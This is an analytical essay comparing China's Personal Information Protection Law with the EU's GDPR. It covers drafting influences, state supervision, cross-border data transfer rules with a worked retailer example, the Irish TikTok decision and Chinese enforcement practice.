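A 1998 American statute required parental consent before websites collected data from children under 13, and in 2019 the CAC issued rules for children under 14, the age limit that the PIPL uses. The grade for parental consent therefore differs from the treatment by Li and Chen, who list it with withdrawal among the conditions for valid consent that the GDPR introduced and the PIPL shares.

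The low grade for correction, deletion and breach notices may understate European influence, because the test can miss borrowing that took place in stages. Li and Chen think the Cybersecurity Law itself imitated European rules on these points. If so, the PIPL inherited them from a Chinese law that had already borrowed them. A non-binding national standard, the Personal Information Security Specification, may have played a similar part. *Personal Data, Global Effects* (Lee 2021) describes it as the main regulatory reference in China after its release in May 2018, the month the GDPR began to apply.

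Similar provisions can also be mistaken for borrowing if nobody checks the legislative records. Article 70 of the PIPL allows consumer organisations to sue handlers who violate many people's rights, and Article 80 of the GDPR gives non-profit bodies a comparable role. But National People's Congress Standing Committee papers show that in August 2021 the China Consumers Association asked for consumer organisations to be added, to bring the PIPL into line with China's own consumer protection law.

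English translations can also mislead readers comparing the two laws. DigiChina translates *chulizhe* (处理者) as "handler", while China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China(2021)* (2021) uses "personal information processor" throughout. Lee explains that in other Chinese texts the word had meant a "processor" in the GDPR's sense, a contractor that processes data for someone else. In the Chinese law, its GDPR equivalent is the "controller", so a reader who matched the English words would compare the wrong duties. Creemers, Shi and Dudley's *Translation* (2020) of the first draft originally called one requirement "specific consent", which the translators later changed to "separate consent". Since the GDPR defines valid consent as "specific", the first version made the two laws look more alike than they are.

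### The earlier American model

Before the PIPL, Chinese legislators also looked to the United States, where privacy law consists largely of separate rules for particular industries and groups of consumers. Li and Chen see considerable American influence on the part of Chinese data protection that developed within consumer law. They add that a consumer approach suited China's political system, which treats the state's own use of data separately.

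The consumer provisions that followed the legislature's 2012 resolution were brief and relied on notice and consent, in which a business tells people what it will do with their data and gets their agreement. In practice, businesses could often infer agreement or let people opt out afterwards. Li and Chen doubt that the rule had much effect. They also find similarities with consent under the EU's 1995 directive, so the influence was not only American.

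Notice and consent remained central to the PIPL. Liu described them to the Standing Committee in 2020 as the core of the rules on handling personal information. In the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for using data and has no priority over the rest. Article 13 of the PIPL also lists other grounds, including a contract with the person, a legal duty and an emergency. It leaves out the most flexible European ground, "legitimate interests", which allows an organisation to weigh its own reasons for using data against the interests of the people concerned. Lee judged that the first draft relied on consent even more than the GDPR did. The drafters had kept notice and consent from the earlier consumer rules and added European conditions, such as the right to withdraw consent.

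### How scholars brought in European rules

The scholars who wrote bills before the PIPL were mostly civil lawyers, working on commission or on their own initiative. Li and Chen contrast them with the specialists who prepare legislation for governments or parliaments in Europe. Official drafters often used the scholars' bills. European rules could therefore enter Chinese law as fully drafted articles, already adapted by people who knew the domestic statutes.

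Zhou Hanhua's bill, which the State Council Informatisation Office commissioned in 2005, was originally meant both to protect personal information and to give the public access to government information. Public access became the subject of a separate regulation in 2008. The GDPR did not yet exist, so the bill drew on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive for elements such as general principles, individual rights and a list of lawful grounds for using data. Li and Chen think the bill's division between public bodies and companies had some influence on the PIPL, which has a separate section on state bodies.

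Zhou was still arguing about the purpose of such a law fifteen years later. In *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), he maintained that control over one's personal information was a new right in public law. He thought civil lawyers had caused years of confusion by grouping it with privacy and trying to fit it into the traditional list of civil rights. His article also shows how a domestic scandal could move legislation without a foreign model. The first draft of the civil code's general part, published in June 2016, did not mention personal information. That August, a student named Xu Yuyu died after fraudsters who had obtained her personal data stole her tuition money. The next draft, in November, included a provision on personal information.

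Wu Xiaoling's 2017 bill came after the EU had adopted the GDPR. It recognised a right to decide over one's own information, known in German constitutional law as informational self-determination. Article 44 of the PIPL similarly gives people the right to know about and decide on the handling of their personal information, unless other laws or regulations provide otherwise. The GDPR grants many specific rights but has no general right to decide in those words. Wu's bill is therefore a closer precedent for Article 44 than the GDPR is, although the legislature's published reports do not mention the bill.

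Zhang Xinbao's 2019 draft drew less on the European list of rights. Zhang and Ge (2019), in *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, presented it as a reference for legislators. It came out of a state-funded project on internet security law at Renmin University in Beijing. According to Li and Chen, its new mechanisms included expert committees, certification, corporate social responsibility, and a government-led system for pooling and sharing resources. The PIPL has neither the committees nor the pooling system, but it uses certification as one way to qualify for sending data abroad and requires the largest platforms to publish social responsibility reports. The GDPR also provides for certification, so the PIPL's drafters could have taken that from either source.

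### The official drafts

Official drafting began in 2018. In the National People's Congress Standing Committee papers, Liu recounts that the drafters commissioned experts to collect Chinese and foreign legislation and write a research report. This account is the best direct evidence that the official drafters studied foreign law with scholars' help, though it does not show which suggestions they accepted or from whom. Liu writes more about domestic pressure, citing 39 motions and suggestions from deputies to the Congress.

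The 70-article draft of October 2020 already contained most of the similarities to the GDPR. Only some of the later changes brought the law closer to the GDPR. The April 2021 revision added the details on withdrawing consent, but it also required large platforms to set up supervisory bodies made up mainly of outsiders, a requirement with no equivalent in the GDPR. In August the committee added a right to data portability and a ban on unreasonable price discrimination by algorithm. The ban was a response to Chinese complaints about companies that used data to charge some customers more.

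In August the committee also added the words "in accordance with the Constitution" to Article 1 of the PIPL, after legislators, experts and members of the public had cited the constitution's provisions on human rights, personal dignity and the privacy of correspondence. The addition made the law's foundation sound more European, since the GDPR also rests on a higher text, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the Charter contains an express right to data protection, and the new words did not create one in China.

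Two further changes moved the text away from the GDPR. The first draft included the "orderly free flow" of personal information among the law's aims, echoing "the free movement of such data" in the GDPR's full title. The final Article 1 does not mention free flow. The draft's examples of sensitive personal information began with race and ethnicity, as does the list in Article 9 of the GDPR. The final law dropped race and ethnicity and added information about a person's "specific identity" and all personal information about children under 14. Neither Chinese version mentioned political opinions or trade union membership, both of which Article 9 covers. The Chinese list is open-ended, so data on ethnicity can still count as sensitive if their misuse could easily harm someone's dignity or safety. The legislature's published reports give no reason for either removal.

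## What the Chinese law kept under state control

The PIPL differs from the GDPR mainly in the role it gives the state: who supervises the law, how it applies to public bodies, and who decides whether data may leave the country. Li and Chen regard supervision as the most fundamental difference, followed by control of data exports.

### Supervision

The authorities that enforce the GDPR may not seek or take instructions from anyone, including the government. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires supervision by an independent authority, so a national parliament cannot lawfully abolish that independence. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early when it replaced his office with a new authority.

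The PIPL contains no such guarantee. Article 60 divides supervision among the CAC, the central ministries and local departments at county level and above. According to Li and Chen, the industry ministry (MIIT) audits mobile apps, the State Administration for Market Regulation may intervene on consumer or competition grounds, and the People's Bank of China supervises data protection in banking. They think this arrangement is partly a legacy of when China protected personal data through consumer law.

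Li and Chen call China's model of supervision much less centralised than the EU's. The EU also divides supervision, but it does so by country. Each national authority covers most sectors in its territory, and a common board coordinates them. Who the supervisors answer to matters more than how many there are. Every supervisor under Article 60 is a government department that takes instructions from higher authorities, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also a Party office that helped to draft the law.

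The CAC combines tasks that EU law divides among several bodies. It leads work on detailed rules and standards, controls the main routes for sending data abroad, and can inspect companies. In the EU, the European Commission writes the standard contracts for data exports, national authorities investigate and impose fines, and courts can overrule both. A ministry may supervise companies well, but it has difficulty when another part of the state misuses data, because both belong to the same hierarchy.

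### Public bodies

Articles 33 to 37 of the PIPL deal with state organs. Article 33 applies the whole law to them except where these articles set a special rule. Article 34 allows them to handle personal information to carry out their statutory duties, within the powers and procedures set by laws or administrative regulations, and only as far as those duties require. Article 35 obliges them to inform the people concerned, unless the law requires secrecy or informing people would impede their work. Article 36 requires them to store the information in mainland China and to carry out a security assessment if they truly need to send it abroad. Article 37 extends these rules to other organisations that exercise public functions under laws and regulations.

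Li and Chen find that, as written, most of this differs little from the GDPR. A European tax office doesn't ask taxpayers for consent either, but relies on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest and the exercise of official authority. The local storage requirement is the clearest difference in the text, since the GDPR does not require public bodies to keep data within the EU.

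The exception to the duty to inform people is also wider in China. Article 35 has no procedure for deciding when notice would impede a state body's work, so the body itself apparently decides. Article 23 of the GDPR lets a member state restrict the right to be informed only through a legislative measure that defines the restriction's scope and safeguards, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate.

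Under Article 68 of the PIPL, if a state organ neglects its duties, its superior body or the supervising department orders it to correct the failure, and the officials responsible face discipline. The law sets no fines for public bodies, which is not unusual, since the GDPR lets each member state decide whether to fine its own. But in Europe, the authority that can order a ministry to stop using data is outside the government.

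### A protected interest

China's Civil Code recognises privacy as a right but personal information only as a protected interest, whereas EU law treats both privacy and the protection of personal data as fundamental rights. The PIPL grants individuals specific rights against handlers, such as access and correction, but it is an ordinary statute, and other statutes can limit those rights.

A fundamental right also binds the EU's legislature because the Court of Justice can annul laws that violate it, whereas Chinese courts cannot annul a statute. In April 2014 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that had required telecoms companies to store records of their customers' communications for six months to two years, because it interfered too far with privacy and data protection.

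The Civil Code calls personal information an "interest" rather than a right, and Li and Chen expect this lower status to matter when protecting personal information conflicts with economic growth or cyber sovereignty. They say only that it is "presumably" less protected than other civil rights. Their caution is justified because the label makes little difference by itself. Even if the Civil Code had called personal information a right, Chinese courts would have had no power to strike down a law that violated it.

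### Vague wording as a technique

Li and Chen treat reverse-detailing, which means deliberately making European rules vaguer, as a distinct legislative technique. Their example is the limit on storage. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows organisations to keep identifiable data only for as long as their purposes require, with an exception for data kept solely for public archives, research or statistics, subject to safeguards.

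Article 19 of the PIPL is worded more strictly, limiting storage to the shortest period necessary, but a law or administrative regulation can override that limit for any reason. The State Council issues administrative regulations, so it can extend storage periods without contradicting the PIPL or asking the legislature to amend it. For example, the government could have the police keep travel records for decades without the PIPL mentioning it.

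The contrast with Europe is less sharp than Li and Chen suggest. German tax law requires retailers to keep invoices for years, and the GDPR accepts such legal duties as grounds for using data. But European courts can review the laws that require storage, as the Court of Justice did with the telecoms directive. The wide exception in China's law matters more because China has no comparable review.

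Article 19 is vague enough to give officials a great deal of room, but we cannot tell from its wording alone whether the drafters intended this. Chinese statutes often state a rule briefly and leave the details to regulations, including in fields where the drafters had no European model to work around. Li and Chen themselves compare the level of detail in the PIPL's section on individual rights with that of Article 12 of the EU's 1995 directive, which was similarly brief even though its drafters had no doctrine of cyber sovereignty to protect.

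### What the GDPR leaves to the state

The PIPL is in one respect broader than the GDPR on national security. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A separate directive governs the use of data by police and prosecutors. The PIPL has no such exclusions, so on paper it applies to China's intelligence services. The GDPR also allows public bodies to use data without consent and permits restrictions on people's rights for defence and public security. Li and Chen point out that, before the PIPL, Finland's data protection act of 1987 referred expressly to the security of the state, though the act that replaced it in 1999 dropped the reference.

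Someone who compared only the texts would therefore find a smaller gap than commentators often describe. The two systems differ much more in what an individual can do about a decision that the government wants to keep. Two European cases that began with complaints by the Austrian Max Schrems show how much an individual can achieve there. Mondaq's *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局*, a guide for Chinese companies expanding into Europe, describes both.

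In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance programmes. Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States without adequate protection. The authority refused to investigate, because the European Commission had approved such transfers under an agreement called Safe Harbour. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. In 2015 that court declared Safe Harbour invalid, on the ground that American law did not ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. It also held that a national authority must examine such a complaint independently, even when the Commission has approved the transfers.

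The end of Safe Harbour affected more than 4,500 companies, and in 2016 the Commission and the American government replaced it with a stricter agreement, the Privacy Shield. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck that down too, because American surveillance powers were too broad and Europeans had no effective remedy in court. The court left in place standard contractual clauses, the model contracts written by the Commission that companies use to send data abroad. But companies using them must now assess the law of the destination country, add safeguards if that law undermines the contract, and stop the transfer if the safeguards are not enough.

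One citizen's complaints thus twice ended an arrangement that the EU's executive had negotiated with a close ally and that thousands of companies depended on. A Chinese customer who objected to a data export approved by the CAC would have no independent authority to complain to, and no court could strike down the statute that allowed the approval.

The rulings concerned American intelligence services, so they are weaker evidence about Europe's own. Critics can fairly object that the Court of Justice held the United States to a standard that the GDPR does not impose on the member states' agencies. The court reduced this inconsistency in October 2020, when it ruled in *Privacy International*, a British case, that EU law limits governments that order telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk, even for national security. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still govern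 data that an agency collects directly, without using a company.

### Routes for sending data abroad

Article 40 of the PIPL requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle more personal information than a limit set by the CAC, to store that information in China. A company that needs to send personal information abroad has three main routes under Article 38: a security assessment by the CAC, certification by a specialised body, or the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient. Laws, regulations, treaties and the CAC can add others. Certification and standard contracts have counterparts in Article 46 of the GDPR, but Li and Chen find the Chinese options narrower and centred on the CAC.

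The security assessment is the main export route without a European counterpart. Under measures the CAC adopted in 2022, it covers the risks that a data export poses to national security, the public interest, and the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations. A company that disputes the result has 15 working days to ask the CAC for a second assessment, whose result is final.

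Article 39 also requires companies to tell people who will receive their data and why, and to obtain their separate consent. Li and Chen read this consent as necessary whichever export route the company takes, but the CAC's standard contract requires it only where the company relies on consent for the export. Unlike the PIPL, the GDPR lets explicit consent alone justify a transfer in specific situations.

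On 22 March 2024 the CAC issued provisions that relaxed the system. They exempt a company from all three procedures when it needs to send data abroad to perform a contract with the person concerned, such as a cross-border purchase or a hotel booking. Transfers needed for emergencies or for managing staff across borders are also exempt. Li and Chen observe that the PIPL lacks the GDPR's list of exceptions for specific situations, but these exemptions now provide part of such a list. Free trade zones may also draw up their own lists of restricted data, and companies there can export anything not listed without the three procedures. State Council regulations in force since January 2025 added an exemption for exports needed to fulfil a legal duty.

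If no exemption applies, the procedure depends on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. The table gives the thresholds for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure.

| People affected since 1 January | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | No procedure | Standard contract or certification |
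| 10,000 to 99,999 | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

The CAC and the market regulator issued separate measures for the certification route in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The measures use the same thresholds, and a certificate is valid for three years.

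### Foreign authorities and countermeasures

Article 41 of the PIPL also forbids companies from giving personal information stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Article 48 of the GDPR, which has a similar purpose, makes foreign orders for personal data unenforceable unless they rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. But the GDPR still allows a company to comply if it has another lawful ground for the transfer, whereas the PIPL requires official approval.

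Articles 42 and 43 have no counterpart in the GDPR. Under Article 42, the CAC can restrict or prohibit the supply of personal information to foreign organisations that violate Chinese citizens' data rights or harm China's national security or public interest, and can publicly list those organisations. Article 43 allows China to respond when another country takes discriminatory measures against it in data protection. Creemers and Webster first translated China's response as "retaliatory" measures and later as "reciprocal" ones. Under either translation, the article makes personal data a matter between states, as the doctrine of cyber sovereignty does with networks and data in general.

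### A retailer in Shanghai

Suppose a clothing retailer in Shanghai, part of a German group, wants to send the records of 600,000 customers to the head office in Frankfurt in March so that the head office can analyse their purchases. Each record contains a customer's name, address and purchases. The retailer doesn't operate critical infrastructure, and no authority has classified its records as "important data", which would require a security assessment however many people they covered.

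The retailer first checks the exemptions. The one for contracts does not apply, because the customers bought their clothes in Shanghai and the analysis in Frankfurt is not necessary to perform a contract with them. If they had ordered from Germany, the retailer could send the data needed for delivery without any procedure. The result might also differ if the retailer were in Shanghai's free trade zone, which has its own list. Outside the zone, the retailer may choose between certification and the standard contract, because its 600,000 customers fall between the thresholds of 100,000 and 1 million. Under the CAC's 2022 measures it would have needed a security assessment, because the threshold for ordinary data was then 100,000 people.

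The retailer chooses the standard contract. Before sending anything, it assesses the effect on its customers and signs the contract with the head office. The export can begin once the contract takes effect, and the retailer must file the contract and its assessment with the CAC's Shanghai office within ten working days of that date. The same steps would apply if the retailer kept the records on a server in Shanghai and let staff in Frankfurt view them, because remote access from abroad counts as an export under the PIPL, as it does under the GDPR, according to Mondaq.

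In September the head office asks for the bank account details of another 12,000 customers, to handle refunds centrally. The PIPL classes financial accounts as sensitive. The retailer's exports now cover 612,000 people, far below the limit of 1 million, but 12,000 is above the separate limit of 10,000 for sensitive data, so the retailer has to apply for a security assessment. The CAC has 45 working days from accepting the application and can take longer in complicated cases. If the retailer passes, the result is valid for three years. The retailer cannot send 9,000 of the records under the contract and the rest separately, because the limit applies to the year's total and the rules forbid companies to split exports to stay under it.

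Now suppose that a retailer in Frankfurt wants to send the same kinds of records about German customers to Shanghai. The Commission has never found that China protects personal data adequately, though fifteen countries and territories had such a finding in May 2025 (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2025). The retailer therefore signs the Commission's standard clauses with the company in Shanghai and, following the 2020 ruling, studies whether Chinese law would undermine them. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold and requires no permission for transfers under these clauses. Adding 12,000 sets of bank details increases the harm that a leak or an official demand could cause, so the retailer may need stronger safeguards. But the procedure stays the same, and bank details are not among the GDPR's special categories of data.

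The Shanghai retailer may have to wait for an official decision, but it can then rely on the result for three years. The Frankfurt retailer can start sooner, but it has to assess another country's intelligence laws itself, and a regulator may conclude years later that its assessment was wrong.

### The TikTok decision

This happened to TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. Employees in China had remote access to data about European users, which TikTok stored in Singapore and the United States. The Irish authority supervises TikTok on behalf of the other European authorities because TikTok's main European establishment is in Ireland. The authority opened an inquiry in September 2021 and reached its decision on 30 April 2025, after the other authorities raised no objections to a draft.

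The Data Protection Commission found two infringements and fined TikTok 530 million euros. Of this, 485 million was for sending data to China without verifying, guaranteeing and demonstrating protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. The other 45 million was for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, did not name China as a destination or explain the remote access. The commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it brought them into line with the GDPR within six months.

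TikTok had acknowledged in its own assessment that parts of Chinese law ruled out a finding of equivalence, citing the laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence, among others. It argued that these laws did not apply to its European data, because Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data stored outside China. The regulator replied that employees who viewed the data in China were processing it on computers there. In April 2025 TikTok admitted that, contrary to the evidence it had given, some European data had been stored on servers in China. In July the regulator opened a separate inquiry into that storage.

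This decision is the closest a European regulator has come to an official assessment of Chinese law in a case of this kind, but it is indirect because the regulator relied on TikTok's account of the law and did not conduct a full study of its own. The regulator found that TikTok had failed to show that the data were safe, not that Chinese law makes every transfer unlawful. The legal obstacle lay in the four named laws, which all give the state security powers or duties. Better rules for companies in the PIPL would not remove those powers.

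TikTok's appeal automatically suspended payment of the fines but not the order to stop the transfers, Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports. The High Court suspended that order in November 2025, reasoning that the risk to users was limited and temporary while TikTok's losses would be nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, RTÉ reports, so the transfers could continue while the High Court considered the appeal.

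The court gave its main ruling in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* on 3 June 2026 (Mulcahy, 2026). According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court upheld both findings of infringement. It held that a regulator need not examine a foreign country's laws itself, because a gap in the company's assessment is enough to establish a breach. But it found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures made no difference to its orders. The court therefore set the corrective orders aside and sent them back for a new decision. An independent court thus corrected an independent regulator that had ruled against a powerful company, whereas under the Chinese measures a dispute over a security assessment ends with the CAC's second decision.

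By the end of June the regulator was reconsidering the transfer ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The High Court ruled separately on the fines on 30 June (Mulcahy (2026), in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner [Administrative Fines]*). Enforcement in Europe can be slow even though its regulators are independent. Irish data protection fines become payable only after a court confirms them. By September 2026 companies had paid barely 20 million of the roughly 4.5 billion euros that the regulator had imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

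## Whom the Chinese law binds in practice

The PIPL applies to ministries and police forces as well as companies, but scholars disagree about whom it restrains in practice. Jia's *Authoritarian Privacy* quotes Rogier Creemers, one of the law's translators, who sees the section on state bodies as a balance between disciplining government departments and leaving the police and security services free to carry out surveillance. EU Cyber Direct says the law "mostly targets private industry" and, unlike the GDPR, does not try to create a general privacy framework that people can enforce against anyone. *Assessing the Chinese Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Beyond* (Wang, Chang and Chen, 2025) also finds few limits on the public sector.

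Li and Chen predict that cyber sovereignty will cause the application of China's law to diverge from European practice.

Jia asks instead why a government that watches its citizens so closely would protect their privacy at all. China is not unusual in this respect. The American organisation Freedom House rates about 35 of the more than 130 countries with data privacy laws as not free, and about 40 more as partly free. Jia argued in 2024 that the Communist Party and the government it controls use privacy law to win legitimacy. They present themselves as protecting citizens from criminals, greedy companies and careless local officials, which he says makes people more willing to tolerate the state's own surveillance.

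These views are partly compatible, because one concerns the law's reach, another its future and the third its purpose. They differ most over state bodies. If the PIPL is only a law for companies, the authorities have little reason to enforce it against other parts of the state. On Jia's account, they sometimes have a reason, because a local official who misuses data can anger the public as much as a company can.

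### Why an authoritarian state would protect privacy

Jia accepts that economic growth, foreign influence and national security all contributed to China's turn to privacy law, but thinks even together they leave too much unexplained.

Chinese online retail grew very fast without a strong privacy law, which counts against the economic explanation that people shop and borrow online more readily when they trust companies with their data. Its share of the global market rose from less than 1 per cent at the start of the 2010s to over 40 per cent, and it overtook the American market in 2013, before most of China's data protection rules existed. Businesses tended to see privacy law as a cost. Tencent's research centre published several pieces arguing that strict data protection had hurt European companies, and Zhang Xinbao, who drafted the 2019 bill, said that the PIPL's largest effect on companies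 was the high cost of compliance. Regulators also invoked privacy during the campaign against technology companies that began in late 2020 and cost the sector about a trillion dollars.

This rules out growth as the only motive, but officials may still have thought that a mature digital economy needed more trust than a young one. *Contextualizing Personal Information* (Wang, 2024) gives growth a much larger role, arguing that the Chinese state devised the legal concept of personal information with economic growth in mind.

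Influence abroad is a plausible motive for the law, because a law close to the GDPR could help Chinese companies obtain data from other countries and give China more say over international rules. Jia objects that work on a privacy law began in the early 2000s, before the leadership treated data as a strategic resource or promoted cyber sovereignty abroad. That shows something else started the drafting, but the leadership had geopolitical reasons as well by the time the law passed in 2021. The wish for influence abroad also cannot explain domestic campaigns against data thieves.

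National security is the hardest motive to rule out, since rules that protect personal data from thieves also protect it from foreign spies. Jia argues that the two aims overlap only when the data or the people it describes are sensitive. Most of the crimes the police publicise are ordinary, such as stealing old people's details to sell them fraudulent health products, or copying names and addresses from delivery slips. When Xi Jinping reported to the Party Congress in 2022, he mentioned the protection of personal information once, next to workplace safety and the safety of food and drugs. A notice from the Party and government before the 2021 New Year holidays listed violations of citizens' personal information among the risks to social stability.

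Jia bases his own explanation on official speeches, articles on the legislature's website, state media, campaigns, and the "model cases" that courts, prosecutors and police publish to advertise their work and guide their colleagues. One article about the PIPL on the legislature's website, for example, is titled "Shining a Sword Through Legislation". In 2018, Robin Li, a founder of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience. The next day the state broadcaster CCTV replied that users had no choice and called for stronger rules.

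A state that writes about its own laws will usually describe itself as a protector, so much of this material would look the same whatever the leadership's motives were. It is better evidence of how the leadership wants people to see the PIPL than of why it passed the law. The public anger is stronger evidence, because it came before the law and the state did not invent it. In a 2006 media survey, 74 per cent of respondents wanted stricter privacy laws. In 2019 users of Zao, an app that put their faces into film scenes, found that its terms gave the company perpetual rights to their images. They flooded Apple's Chinese app store with complaints. The industry ministry (MIIT) then summoned the company's representatives and ordered changes.

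Jia's further claim, that privacy law makes people more tolerant of state surveillance, is less well supported. He cites a 2019 survey in which 52 per cent of Chinese respondents supported government surveillance, compared with 47 per cent in the United Kingdom, 40 per cent in Germany and 38 per cent in the United States. But the survey was done two years before the PIPL passed, so the law cannot have caused the result, and respondents in China may have been reluctant to criticise the government. He also acknowledges that the protests against pandemic lockdowns in late 2022 targeted central leaders as well as local ones.

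### Enforcement against companies

The largest penalty under the PIPL is the $1.2 billion fine the CAC imposed on DiDi in July 2022, a year after opening its review. The CAC based the fine on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL. It found that DiDi had illegally collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data, and 1.4 million pieces of information about family relationships.

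The legal basis for the decision against DiDi was doubtful, because the PIPL took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began, and Jia notes that it could not technically apply to earlier conduct. Commentators were also puzzled that a case about cybersecurity ended in a decision mainly about privacy. Jia thinks the CAC overstated how much privacy motivated it, but that the violations were serious enough for the concern to be partly real. The case shows how severe enforcement can be, but it is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary company, because DiDi had just defied the authorities over a foreign share listing.

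The CAC's next prominent fine was much smaller. In September 2023 it fined CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, 50 million yuan (about 7 million dollars) for illegally handling personal information. This case also began as a cybersecurity review.

Most enforcement consists of inspections, orders and criminal prosecutions, and much of it began before the PIPL. In 2018 the China Consumers Association found that 91 of the 100 apps it examined collected more data than they needed. Several central agencies set up a joint working group on apps the following year. The table gives official totals that Jia collected.

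| Period | Authority | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Police | 7,647 suspects arrested in 2,868 cases of personal information crime |
| About a year from September 2019 | MIIT | Over 80,000 apps tested, 8,000 ordered to make changes |
| 2019 to 2022 | Prosecutors | Over 28,000 people prosecuted for violating citizens' personal information |
| 2019 to September 2022 | Prosecutors | 8,361 public-interest cases on personal information |

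The agencies reported these figures themselves and had an interest in appearing active. But orders to change 8,000 apps are more than symbolic, and MIIT acted against about four times as many apps in 2021 as in 2020. The pace of enforcement depends heavily on campaigns, in which agencies concentrate on one problem for a limited period after a signal from their superiors. The authorities also use campaigns against pollution and unsafe food. Campaigns show the public that the state is acting, but they make it hard for companies to predict when a violation will lead to a penalty.

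Enforcement of the rules on sending personal information abroad came later. In 2025 the police penalised Dior's Shanghai company under the PIPL. According to JD Supra's *First Cross-Border PI Transfer Penalty Highlights Necessity of Tailoring Data Compliance Frameworks*, this was the first time the authorities had publicly penalised a company for breaking these rules. They did not disclose the penalty, so other companies could not tell how large the risk was. CAC measures in force since May 2025 also now require a company that handles the data of more than 10 million people to audit its compliance at least once every two years.

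Strict rules for companies do not necessarily keep data from the state. Zhang (2021) describes the central bank's plan for a national credit database, which depended on data held by technology companies. The companies had resisted handing it over, citing consumer privacy. After the authorities suspended the share offering of the payments company Ant Group, the central bank had a much stronger position and pressed ahead. The companies' appeal to privacy may have been self-interested, but for a time it helped keep their customers' data from a state body.

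### Which harms the authorities pursue

Focal point theory offers another explanation for this record, one that does not depend on the leadership's wish for popularity. Ding and colleagues apply it to Chinese data protection in *Same text, different meaning*. A focal point is the choice that stands out to people who need to coordinate but cannot agree in advance. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, for instance, may both go to the main clock. Similarly, officials in many separate agencies who have to apply a briefly worded law will tend to concentrate on the risks that all of them already recognise.

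The article finds three such risks in earlier Chinese laws, court practice and public concerns: harm to large numbers of people, economic loss, and threats from third parties. These risks explain why China's enforcement priorities differ from Europe's even where the two laws use similar words. China and Europe also differ in what counts as personal information, the rules on automated decisions and the design of the enforcement authorities. Enforcement that seems to outsiders to be for show may therefore reflect local views about which risks matter.

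The theory fits many of Jia's examples. The fraudsters who stole Xu Yuyu's tuition money in 2016 were third parties who caused an economic loss, and DiDi's violations affected enormous numbers of people. None of the three risks draws attention to what the state does with data, so officials might neglect the danger of state misuse without anyone ordering them to.

The focal-point theory and Jia's theory predict many of the same cases, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they differ. One arose in 2019, when the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission reviewed road safety regulations in Gansu and Inner Mongolia. The regulations allowed traffic police to search drivers' phone records after an accident to check whether they had been using their phones. Nobody lost money and no outside criminal was involved, but many drivers had complained online. The commission concluded that the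 searches had no legal basis and violated citizens' freedom and privacy of correspondence, a phrase from Article 40 of China's constitution. The regional legislatures removed the provisions. The case fits Jia's theory better, though it is only one case and the commission applied older principles, not the PIPL.

### What individuals can win in court

The best-known Chinese privacy suit is also older than the PIPL. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued Hangzhou Safari Park because it required visitors to scan their faces to enter. He claimed that the park had violated his rights under contract and consumer law. The court awarded him compensation and ordered the park to delete his biometric data. It rejected wider demands, including the deletion of all the biometric data the park had collected, and its judgment did not end the face-scan requirement.

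The political reaction went further than the judgment. The *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, celebrated the outcome and told readers they could "bravely say 'no' to facial recognition". In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued sixteen provisions on civil cases about facial recognition. Under one of them, courts were to support residents who asked for another way to enter their building when the manager required a face scan. Disputes over such scans had spread during the pandemic.

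Since the PIPL took effect, courts have sometimes worked with regulators to enforce it. In Zhejiang, for example, a court found that an estate agency had broken the law by collecting facial data without consent, and advised the local market regulator to step in. The regulator fined the agency and inspected similar businesses without warning.

It is hard to tell how often individuals win. The plaintiffs succeeded in all of the model cases that the high courts of Guangdong and Zhejiang published, but the courts chose those cases to showcase their work. The Hangzhou Internet Court's selection also included cases meant to clarify points of law, and plaintiffs won only half of the cases in that selection. Jia searched the national database of judgments in August 2023 and found 165 entries that mentioned the PIPL. He classifies 83 as criminal, 50 as civil and only one as administrative, the category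 for suits against government bodies. The database is incomplete, so these counts are not reliable, but they give no sign that citizens often use the PIPL against the state.

### Cases against state bodies

State bodies have legal duties to protect personal data. DigiChina's *How will China’s Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?*, written about the draft PIPL, notes that the constitution entitles citizens to compensation when state bodies infringe their rights, and that Article 1039 of the Civil Code expressly covers state bodies. The most active enforcers of these duties are the procuratorates, China's public prosecutors, who can sue in the public interest. Their personal information cases rose from 147 in 2019 to 2,276 in 2021, and to 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022. These totals include suits against companies and individuals as well as action against government departments.

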